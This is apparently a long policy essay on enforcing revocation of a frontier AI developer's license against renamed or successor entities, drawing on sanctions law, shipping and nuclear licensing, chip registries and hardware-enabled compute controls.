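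The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in South Korea on October 30. In return, China agreed to suspend for a year its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, and promised to keep studying the risks from unlisted affiliates, but did not mention the US-China trade truce. A few days before that date, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, again without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links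 the extension to the truce.

The old standard applies again during the suspension. The evidence about diversion had not obviously changed in those six weeks. The United States needed something from China, and suspending the rule was one of the things it could offer in return.

A government that protects Lab A might make a similar bargain. It could offer minerals, market access or cooperation on an unrelated dispute if the other states stopped applying the revocation to Lab A's sister company. Writing the rule on related companies into the treaty would make this harder, because no single government could then suspend the rule. But the other parties could still agree not to enforce it, and might well do so if the offer were good enough.

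### Control tests in two English cases

A control test should be harder to evade than one based on shareholdings, because it applies to whoever gives the orders. The *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026), from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes the aim as stopping sanctioned people from hiding behind complicated company structures, trusts or proxies.

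British sanctions on Russia extend to a company if a sanctioned person meets either of two conditions. The first is that the person holds more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove most of the board. A stake of exactly 50 percent is not enough, though it is under the American test. The second is that it would be reasonable to expect the person to be able, if they chose, to get the company's affairs conducted as they wished, by whatever means. Parliament had used similar words in a 2003 law on broadcasting licenses because the government thought the previous definition let people arrange to have control in practice without having it on paper.

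This wording is hard to apply when the sanctioned person rules a country. In *Mints v National Bank Trust*, a Russian bank was suing members of the Mints family in London. Russia's central bank owned almost all of the bank, and the family argued that President Vladimir Putin, whom Britain had sanctioned, controlled it through the central bank. The court therefore could not give judgment for the bank, they said. The High Court judge held that control through political office did not count.

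The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2023, in *Mints -v- PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023). It found no limit in the regulations on how a person might exercise control. It accepted that, on this reading, Putin might control every company in Russia, and thought that ministers and Parliament should change the regulations if they disliked the result. These remarks were not binding, because the court had already decided that it could give judgment even for a sanctioned party. But they alarmed lawyers, since Britain might accidentally have frozen the assets of an entire economy. Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control* quotes government guidance under which Putin does not control every Russian entity merely because he is president, and a finding that someone controls a private company needs evidence about that company.

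A High Court judge read the test more narrowly less than six weeks after the appeal. Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, had sold 950,000 barrels of Nigerian crude to a Senegalese company, Der Mond, which stopped paying. Der Mond argued that paying Litasco would make money available to Putin. Foxton (2023), in *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor*, was willing to assume that Putin could take control of Litasco if he decided to, but held that the better reading of the test required "an existing influence" over the company, because otherwise Putin would control companies he had never heard of. Since the sanction concerned money, the judge also considered whether Putin could direct how Litasco used the payment, and nobody had produced evidence that he could.

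Neither reading is quite right for an AI license. The broad reading would treat every laboratory in the country as part of Lab A because the government could take over any of them, so one violation would shut down the country's whole AI industry. That might be a deliberate policy, but it should not follow by accident from the definition of control.

The narrow reading would cover the sister company if the regulator could show that the state fund directed its research. Ownership and the right to appoint the board would usually be enough to show this. The narrow reading would be less effective if the government asked a loyal businessman to found the successor with private money. The government could leave the new company alone until it had a license and take over its research later, so the regulator would find no existing influence when the company applied.

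The regulator could partly solve this by following Foxton's approach and asking who controls the relevant activity. It should find out who approves training runs, who can order a model's release, who pays for the chips and who has access to the weights. It should also require a licensed developer to report any change in these arrangements, and the license should lapse if the government takes over those decisions.

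Control is expensive to judge, even with a good definition. The British government asked companies and lawyers about its ownership and control test in early 2026 and received 42 responses. O'Kane (2026) reports in *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* that problems arose most often under the Russia sanctions and in cases involving state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Respondents also found it costly to reach a judgment on limited information. A&O Shearman's *UK OFSI and HMT publish insights from call for evidence* (2026) uses the term "hypothetical control" for what a person could do but may not be doing. A state is normally in this position with a developer it backs.

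BIS avoided these questions in a November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule depends partly on the country where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The location of a headquarters is much easier to check than who controls a company, but this test treats a careful developer and a reckless one from the same country alike.

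### Whether anyone would be fooled

Evasion may be harder than all this suggests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for regulating developers as organizations and considers the objection that a developer could divide itself to avoid regulation. As an illustration, it suggests regulating any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. A developer that spent $3 billion could split into four companies that spent $750 million each.

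Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this kind of evasion before. Courts can pierce the corporate veil or treat a bankrupt group's companies as one. Labor law has a test for whether several firms are really a single employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work even better in AI, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an attempt at evasion should be obvious.

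This argument is persuasive for the American companies it was meant for, and some of it also holds when a state arranges the restructuring. An unknown company that suddenly operated 100,000 chips would attract attention, whoever had founded it. If it used Lab A's two data centers, foreign intelligence agencies could probably link it to Lab A without examining its shareholders.

But these legal remedies work only if a court or regulator has power over the companies involved. An American judge can order two American companies to disclose their records, then treat them as one. Lab A's government, however, controls the company register and may influence the courts, so other governments might be certain that the sister company was Lab A's successor and still be unable to stop it. Obvious evasion helps a regulator mainly by making it easier to persuade other states to act.

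A state can also make the evidence less obvious than a private owner could. Governments reorganize their companies for many ordinary reasons, such as budgets, elections and rivalry between ministries. If a country had a dozen other AI laboratories, its government could send 50 of Lab A's 600 researchers to each, and none of them would look much like Lab A afterwards. However, this would break up Lab A's team, so the revocation would still have achieved something.

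A spending threshold works especially poorly when a state supports the developer. If a ministry provided $2.2 billion worth of chips and electricity for free, a developer that used $3 billion of resources would report only $800 million of spending and fall below Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold without splitting up. A regulator should therefore count all the resources a developer uses, whoever pays for them.

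### Real changes of ownership

Some companies change owners to comply with the rules, and a regime that treated every change of ownership as evasion would remove a reason to comply. Changes of ownership can work very differently, as two cases from sanctions and export controls show.

In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and companies linked to him, including the energy and metals group En+ and the aluminum producer it controlled, Rusal. Aluminum prices rose sharply because Rusal was one of the world's largest producers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on the companies in January 2019 but kept them on Deripaska himself.

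In return, Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. The Treasury also barred him from voting more than 35 percent of the shares and required independent trustees to vote others, including some owned by people connected with him. He could not collect dividends while he was under sanctions. Most of En+'s directors had to be independent of him, and half had to be American or British. The companies also had to accept audits and report regularly to the Treasury.

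Critics thought the Treasury had been too generous. The New York Times reported that month that Deripaska and his allies would together still own a majority of En+. A Senate attempt to block the deal fell three votes short of the 60 it needed. The criticism shows why the voting restrictions were necessary, since an owner with a 45 percent stake passes an ownership test but can easily control the company if friends hold another 10 percent.

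Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, separated more fully from Honor, its brand of cheaper phones. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and rules adopted in 2020 cut off most of its supply of advanced chips. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor to a new company, whose backers included Honor's dealers and a group owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares in Honor and have no role in managing it.

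By early 2021, Honor could buy American chips again and had agreements with suppliers including Qualcomm and Intel. The Affiliates Rule would not have affected Honor had it existed then, because Huawei held no stake in the company. But Honor had taken over thousands of Huawei's employees and its phone designs, and in August 2021 fourteen Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list it. The Washington Post reported the next month that officials were evenly divided, with the Pentagon and the Energy Department for listing Honor and the Commerce and State Departments against. The US government did not list it at that time.

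Whether Honor was a reformed company or a successor entity depends on what the restrictions were for. If the United States wanted to keep chips away from Huawei, the sale worked, since Huawei no longer owned the business that used them. If it wanted to weaken a team of Chinese engineers, the sale defeated the purpose. Deripaska's case is simpler because nobody objected to Rusal's smelters. The Treasury wanted to separate the companies from their owner, which it could do without changing the factories or the workforce.

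Lab A is different because the regime revoked its license for what the laboratory did. Selling Lab A to a new owner would be a good remedy if the state fund had ordered the violation over the researchers' objections, but a poor one if the researchers had hidden the violation from the fund. A regulator would have to establish who was responsible before deciding what needed to change.

### Licensing a reformed successor

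A developer whose license has been revoked needs some way to become eligible again. If its government believes that no successor will ever get a license, the government has little to lose by moving the work into a military institute.

The Entity List's removal procedure would be a poor model. BIS lets a listed firm submit a written request with supporting documents. BIS reviews the request first, which can take more than 30 days, and then a committee of officials from several departments decides within 30 days of receiving it. The firm remains restricted while it waits. The decision is final, and BIS's guidance does not list what a firm must do to succeed. Removal also requires a unanimous vote, which in an international body would let any member keep a foreign competitor out of the market forever, however much the competitor had reformed.

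Published conditions and a majority vote would be fairer. The regulator could license a successor to Lab A if it met conditions such as these:

- **Cause.** The successor would explain how the violation happened and show what it had changed. If the managers had concealed a training run, a new shareholder would not be enough.
- **Ownership and votes.** If the state fund had ordered the violation, it would have to sell its shares or hand its votes to trustees, as Deripaska did. The trustees should come from outside the country, because a government can put pressure on its own citizens.
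- **Models and records.** The successor would give inspectors Lab A's training records and account for every known copy of its weights. It could not use a model that Lab A had trained in breach of the rules unless the regulator approved it.
- **Access.** Inspectors could visit without the government's permission in each case. The government would have to agree to this in writing before the regulator issued the license.
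- **Probation.** The license would expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, so that a deadlock among the members would end the permission instead of extending it.

Probation should also limit total computation, because a limit on each run would achieve little by itself. At the rate assumed earlier, a successor with both of Lab A's data centers could complete about 125 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

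Trustees and independent directors are weaker protection against a state than against a billionaire. Deripaska could not change Russian law to recover his votes, but Lab A's government could quickly nationalize the successor. En+'s British chairman, Greg Barker, who had helped negotiate the agreement, left in March 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the foreign trustees of an AI developer might have to leave as suddenly. The license should therefore end automatically if the government removes the trustees, takes back its votes or refuses an inspection. The regulator would then not have to prove again that the successor and Lab A were the same developer.

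## Binding data centers, chips and model weights

When a firm holds the license, the regulator has to keep working out which other firms it is connected with. Licensing the data center instead would avoid much of that work. Lab A can become Polar Computing in an afternoon, but its two data centers will still be in the same place and use the same power lines. If training models at a site requires permission for that site, a new company that moves in must apply for its own. Licensing for ships and nuclear power plants already works partly like this.

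### Permanent numbers for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, introduced permanent ship numbers in 1987, partly to prevent fraud. A ship keeps its number even if its name, flag, owner or type changes. According to IMO, the scheme became mandatory in 1996 for most larger passenger and cargo ships, and rules adopted in 2002 require ships to have the number permanently marked in a visible place and again inside. These numbers made it practical for the UN Security Council to list North Korean ships directly in 2016.

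Companies and registered owners have permanent numbers of their own. IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026) confirms that a ship's number cannot be reassigned after its deletion, and that when two companies merge, the smaller one's number is frozen. Under an IMO resolution (2025), a shared database also marks ships if they or their operators are under UN sanctions, or if governments report them as fraudulently registered.

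An IMO number only identifies a ship, which also needs certificates from its flag state to sail. An AI regime would likewise need a permanent number for each data center and chip, and a separate license that the regulator could withdraw.

The numbers help only if someone compares them with the actual ship. In March 2026, a ship that was probably carrying Iranian oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz while broadcasting the identity of the *Jamal*, a gas tanker that had gone to an Indian scrapyard the previous October. Tahir (2026), in *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil*, quotes an analyst who says the trick works because nobody checks the vessel against the digital record in real time. Lloyd's List's *US-blocked VLCC Jaya skirts sanctions with scrapped ship masquerade* describes a US-sanctioned tanker that delivered Iranian crude to a Chinese port in 2025 using the number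 of a ship scrapped in 2022. Another analyst told the paper that more than 50 tankers were using fake identities.

A data center can't easily pass as a different one, because inspectors can go to its coordinates and look. Chips, like ships, can be moved, and a smuggler could label one with the serial number of a chip that has been destroyed. A chip registry would therefore need witnesses when owners destroy chips, and each chip would need an identifier that is harder to copy than a printed number.

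### A license for a named reactor

In April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed a Florida reactor's license. *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License No. DPR-67* allows one company, Florida Power and Light, to operate one reactor at a designated location on Hutchinson Island, at no more than 3,020 megawatts of heat, until March 1, 2056. An AI site license could similarly specify the operator, the data center, the permitted uses, a limit on computation and an end date, which should be much less than 30 years away.

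Section 50.80 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transfer of licenses*, governs changes of operator. Nobody may transfer a reactor license, directly or indirectly, without the NRC's written consent, and this includes transferring control of the company that holds it. The proposed operator must provide the same information about its identity, finances and technical qualifications as a first-time applicant. The NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* gives a new holding company above the existing licensee as an example of an indirect transfer. Section 50.80 requires the companies to get consent before a reorganization like this, whereas under an ownership test the regulator has to discover it and then show that it matters.

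NRC staff reviewing a transfer mostly check whether the new owner can pay to run the plant and eventually dismantle it, since the employees and procedures usually stay the same. That continuity is reassuring at a nuclear plant, but if a sister company applied to take over Lab A's data centers, keeping the same employees and procedures would be the main reason to refuse.

Both models exempt the military. The IMO scheme does not cover warships, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* lets the Defense Department acquire and use authorized reactors without an NRC license. An AI treaty that borrowed from either model would have to drop the military exemption.

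### From the chip factory to the licensed site

A chip registry would start at the factory because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Transfers anywhere else would be refused by default. Owners would report each later move, and inspectors would compare a sample of the chips on site with the registry.

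The regulator would then license the site for named operators and uses. One company might be allowed to train models there, while another could only run models that were already licensed. Inspectors could check the logs for use by anyone else.

The chips themselves could enforce the license. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how:

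1. The regulator writes a digital license for one chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the license and the amount of work the chip may do.
2. The regulator signs the license with a secret cryptographic key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, so a forged license fails.
3. The chip also checks both numbers. This stops the owner from using one license on many chips or using an old license twice.
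4. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

The regulator can revoke permission without entering the building, by no longer issuing licenses. The size of each license determines how much a revoked developer can still do. If Lab A had just received licenses for three months of full use, then at the rate assumed earlier its 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations before they stopped, which is enough for 30 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. With weekly licenses, Lab A could complete only two. Slowing the chips is much weaker than stopping them. In one design, the chips would drop to 1 percent of their normal performance, and Lab A could still finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months.

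Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, so the regulator should treat an unexplained delay as a failed check. An owner who extracted the secret key could put it in another chip and send replies from a place where the original chip is not.

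Only some of the tools for binding data centers, chips and model weights exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are for use and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready.

| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centers | Possible now, with nuclear inspections as a precedent |
| Records of who uses how many chips | Cloud companies already keep them for billing |
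| Location checks by response time | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips |
| International chip registry | Proposal that needs engineering but no basic research |
| International license for an AI site | Proposal |
| Expiring licenses on AI chips | Proposal that needs years of research |

Intel On Demand, a commercial product similar to expiring chip licenses, lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. Nvidia's H100 has counters that could measure its work, but Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than to catch a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had it. A regime that depended on secure metering would therefore be five and a half to eight years away.

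Location checks may arrive sooner. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make them standard. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would include the act in their draft of the annual defense bill. The act would be a national measure against smuggling, and an international regime would need other countries to trust the results of the checks.

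### How many chips anyone can find

Whoever runs a registry would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research group Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed only to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
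| Other small or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In data centers that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Its figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is still ten times as many as Lab A has.

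Satellites can help find data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-class chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that the detection threshold of about 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make a data center of any size harder to find.

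A site at the limit of detection could still do harm. On the assumptions used for Lab A, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Lab A could in principle spread its chips over eleven sites, each slightly too small for the classifier to detect. It would have to do this before inspectors recorded where the chips were, and find spare power and cooling at all eleven sites without anyone revealing the plan.

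### Lab A's moves under a site license

Suppose Lab A held licenses for both data centers, the registry listed all 100,000 chips, and the regulator revoked the licenses.

| Move | Permission to use the data centers |
|---|---|
| 1. Rename Lab A | None, because the company has lost its license under any name |
| 2. Open a subsidiary | None until the regulator approves it as an operator |
| 3. Create a sister company | None until the regulator approves it as an operator |
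| 4. Transfer everything to a military institute | None, unless the treaty exempts the military |

Under a site license, the regulator would still have to judge the new applicant, and a sister company with a clean record might deceive it. But the machines would stay off during the investigation. If that lasted as long as the delay before the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex, Lab A's successor would lose 161 days of computing.

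Violations would also be easier to prove. The regulator could show other governments that an unlicensed site is running, instead of gathering evidence about the sister company's shareholders, managers and staff to prove that it is Lab A's successor. Two data centers with 50,000 chips each would use about 50 megawatts apiece and give off nearly all of it as heat, which infrared cameras on satellites may detect. But heat would not reveal whether the chips were training a model or doing permitted work, so a partly licensed site would still need inspectors or trustworthy meters.

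A site license would not stop the 600 researchers from moving to another licensed data center. To address that, the regulator would need rules on people or on who may use each site.

### A government that keeps the machines running

Lab A's government controls the police, the power supply and the road to the data center, so it could declare the revocation illegitimate and keep the data center running. A license for the building does not give foreign inspectors any means of closing it.

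Expiring chip licenses are meant for this situation, but the attacker would be unusually capable. Engineers working for the government could open the chips, try to read the secret keys, alter the meters or bypass the part that slows the chip down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a sealed enclosure that would erase its keys if anyone tried to open it, and could also be set to disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. Its designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

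Ansari argues that the hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making tampering impossible is too high a standard. This seems right for a government that wants to cheat in secret while remaining in the treaty, but one willing to cheat openly has little reason to fear a broken seal. Chip licenses would probably delay such a government, and other states would have to use that time to cut off replacement chips or apply other penalties.

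States may also refuse to buy chips that foreigners can turn off. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shutdown, since whoever issued the licenses would have great leverage over every country that depended on the chips. A group of states could issue the licenses jointly, but if renewal required unanimous consent, any rival member could shut down Lab A without cause, and if refusing renewal required it, Lab A's government could veto the refusal. A majority vote on renewal that excluded the host state would avoid both problems, though a state with few allies might still prefer to develop its own chips. China's National University of Defense Technology developed its own after losing access to Intel's.

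The regime can also reduce the risk before a violation. It could limit how many chips a country receives until inspectors have access, or place the largest training clusters in countries that have agreed to enforce revocations. Major powers would probably not accept the second condition for their own laboratories. Smaller states that need imported chips might, because they could otherwise get none.

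### Old chips, rented chips and shared buildings

Most of the 20.2 million chips already in use predate any licensing system, and a new law would not add a secure meter to them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering these chips in facilities and monitoring them from outside with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If that left too much doubt, the operator could cut the power. This works for older hardware, but it again requires a host government that lets inspectors in.

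A successor could also leave the two data centers empty and rent computing elsewhere. Cloud companies can refuse customers, and the BIS rule of November 2026 that Morrison Foerster describes targets remote access to AI chips. But Ansari notes that a customer can split its work among providers or find one in a country with weaker rules. On the assumptions used for Lab A, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. If each provider reported any customer that used more than 2 million, a successor could avoid being reported by buying 1.75 million from each of four providers.

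To catch this, providers would have to add up their records and identify customers by their owners and staff as well as their names. A site license therefore moves much of the problem of successor entities to the point of sale, where the cloud provider can refuse service before training starts. Splitting a run is also technically difficult, because chips normally need very fast connections to train one model together. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Frontier models are much larger, but the methods are improving.

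Lab A's data centers might also process hospital records or run a bank's payment system for other tenants, so switching everything off could harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. American nuclear law addresses a similar problem, when people still need a plant's electricity. Under section 2238 of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC can revoke the plant's license, order that someone take possession of the plant, and keep it operating until there is a new licensee, but it must pay just compensation.

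An AI regime could arrange for a neutral company to run the rest of the data center in the same way. The host government would have to agree to this when the site first received its license, because an international regulator could not take possession of a building by itself. With chip licenses, the regulator could refuse renewal only for the chips Lab A had used. It would then have to make sure Lab A did not borrow its neighbors' chips.

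### Smaller training runs

All these controls become harder to apply if developers learn to produce dangerous models with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, before the control of chips in monitored sites or the tracking of new ones. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a tenth, a site could produce it in a month with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the site's cooling equipment would look much like a supermarket's.

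The regulator could lower the threshold for a license, but it would then have to supervise many more sites. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The larger group includes many sites run by ordinary businesses that have never trained a frontier model.

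A registry started early would keep some of its value, because a chip recorded in a large data center stays in the registry when its owner moves it to a small one. If 1,000 of Lab A's chips disappeared, inspectors would at least know they were missing. But the registry would be hard to build later if many more factories could make advanced chips. Ansari warns that the opportunity to build it may last only about as long as it takes to develop the secure hardware.

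Developers can also save computing by starting from an existing model. They can improve it with a training run that stays below the limit, enlarge it, or use it to teach another model. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on this gap in compute thresholds. A successor with Lab A's weights could use any of these methods without repeating the original training run, so the regulator also has to deal with the weights.

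### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data by deception, required the company to delete the data and the algorithms derived from it.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had run a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. By then the company had closed the app and was doing business as Paravision. The order listed both trading names and covered successors, so it still applied to the company under its new name.

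The FTC has since used the same remedy in other cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

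These cases show that a government can treat a model as the product of a violation and stop the company from benefiting from it. An AI regulator could apply the same principle if Lab A trained a model without permission. However, the FTC was enforcing rules on data and consumer deception, and it could take each company to an American court. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but Lab A's managers would have less to fear from making a false statement if their own government wanted them to.

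Inspectors can't make up for this by watching Lab A erase its disks, because no search of its computers could prove that nobody had copied the model months earlier. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A technical proof of deletion has the same limit. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method for small devices in which the inspector fills a device's entire memory with random data and then checks that all of it is there. If it is, there was no room left for the old contents. The method can show that a particular device no longer holds those contents, but the owner may have a copy on another device.

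Running a stolen or hidden model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model with some space for its working data. Scher and colleagues would require a country to declare only clusters larger than sixteen H100s. A military institute could therefore use Lab A's best model on a small scale at a site that satellites would not detect and inspectors had no right to visit. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, so controls on data centers would still prevent most commercial use.

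Encryption might solve part of this problem if Lab A used it from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. Employees could still copy the file, but they could not use the copy on an unapproved device. After revocation, the regulator could refuse to approve new devices and let the licenses of existing ones expire. This approach depends on hardware that does not exist yet, and it cannot protect weights that have already left in readable form.

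A deletion order would still be worth issuing. Without one, a successor found with Lab A's weights could argue that it had bought them legally or was only storing them. If keeping or running the model were banned for everyone, any company, ministry or institute that had the file would be in violation. Inspectors with a sealed copy from the day of revocation could use tests of model descent to identify the original or a modified version. They would probably learn where to look from someone who had worked on the model.

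## Binding people

After a revocation, a regulator could close both of Lab A's data centers and ban anyone from running its models, but the 600 researchers would still know how to build the next one. They remember which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. Britain's CMA treated this kind of know-how as the core of Inflection's business. A rule that applies to the researchers, whoever employs them, should therefore cover the ability to build frontier models.

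There are not many people to track. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter at the frontier. The count would be in the thousands if it included only technical staff at frontier companies, and in the tens of millions if it included every software engineer and chip company employee. If the true figure is 30,000, Lab A employs 2 percent of them. A register of 30,000 people would be far smaller than one of 20.2 million AI chips, but people, unlike chips, can resign, emigrate or go to court.

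Researchers can also do work that controls on data centers would miss. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the researchers would eventually need a big data center to test theirs.

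A regulator could license the people in key posts, ban the people who ran a developer whose license was revoked from running another, or require researchers to report each change of employer.

### Licenses for key staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people at a reactor's controls as well as the plant. An operator must pass a written examination and a practical test, and the license covers a particular plant. The license lasts six years but ends early if the operator leaves the company, which must tell the commission within 30 days.

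An AI regulator could similarly license the people who approve training runs, start them and control access to the weights. Suppose Lab A has 40 such people. If their licenses ended when Lab A lost its own, renaming the lab or forming a subsidiary would not restore them. All 40 would have to apply again before doing the same jobs at a sister company, and the regulator could examine each person's part in the violation.

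The sister company could avoid this by putting 40 other qualified people in those posts and keeping Lab A's experts as advisers. A military institute would need no licensed staff if the regime exempted it. There is also no agreed examination in how to train a frontier model safely. Lab A's managers might pass one easily, because it would test competence and Lab A may have been competent when it broke the rules.

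### Bans on directors

Britain's rule on phoenix companies restricts the reuse of a failed company's name. Disqualification goes further by barring a person from helping to run any company for up to 15 years. Britain disqualified 1,158 directors in 2025/26, for an average of 8.1 years (Mather, *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us*, 2026). In March 2026 the government proposed making disqualification mandatory whenever a company is wound up in the public interest (Freshfields, *UK Corporate Civil Enforcement*, 2026). This would be the closest equivalent to a ban that followed automatically from a revoked AI license.

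These figures count bans, but it is less clear how many banned people stopped running companies. ICAS's *Government proposes major reforms to tackle dodgy directors* notes that insolvency practitioners regularly question whether disqualification works. Parry reports similar doubts because phoenix companies persist.

A ban would do little to Lab A, because the state fund could appoint new directors the next day and employ the old ones as consultants. British law forbids banned people to manage a company even indirectly, but a regulator would need evidence from inside the sister company to prove that they were doing so. A state can also openly ignore a foreign ban, as Iran did when Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded a new weapons research organization after the United States had sanctioned him by name. A ban would have more force if other countries' chip suppliers and cloud companies had to refuse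 any developer that a banned person helped to run.

### Australia's director numbers

Australia has tried to make such people easier to trace. Its main target is phoenix companies, which leave their debts behind. ANAO, the national audit office, reports that these companies had an estimated direct cost of 2.85 to 5.13 billion Australian dollars in 2015–16. Company law made a director's history easy to hide because, as Anderson (2019) pointed out, a new company had to give each director's name, address, and date and place of birth, but no supporting evidence. A repeat offender could list an obliging relative, an invented person or a misspelling of their own name.

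Under an Australian scheme that began in November 2021, each company director has to verify their identity and receives a number for life. More than 3 million people have one, according to the Australian Treasury's *New laws to help Australians know who stands behind a company* (2026). The numbers should make it easier to identify a director whose companies keep failing, but the government has not yet connected them to the companies register. In 2023 it canceled a project to combine more than 30 business registers, when the estimated cost had reached about five times the original figure, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 66, 2025-26* (2026). A law passed in June 2026 requires companies to report their directors' numbers from July 2027. It also lets the companies regulator ban a person for up to three years for refusing to apply for a number.

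There is little evidence so far that the scheme has had any effect. The ATO's *About the Phoenix Taskforce* credits it with helping to prevent false identities, but the ATO gives no separate measure of its effect. The ATO received more than 3,870 reports of suspected phoenix activity in 2025–26, up about 14 percent from the more than 3,400 that Accounting Times reported for 2023–24. The increase could mean more phoenix companies or better reporting. The scheme will be easier to judge a few years after the registers are connected.

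An AI regulator could give every frontier researcher a permanent number and require them to report a new employer within two weeks, without restricting where they work. This register would help most against a slow transfer, such as the one in which Lab A's sister company hires 25 of the lab's researchers each month. After four months the register would show 100 of them at the same new employer, and the regulator could open an investigation 20 months before the transfer was complete. The regulator should connect the register to its list of licensed developers from the start, because Australia's numbers have been of limited use without a similar connection.

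A military institute would probably classify its staff list, so the researchers would stop reporting. But if several hundred of Lab A's staff disappeared from the register in one month, other governments would know whom to look for.

### Blackwater's guards in Iraq

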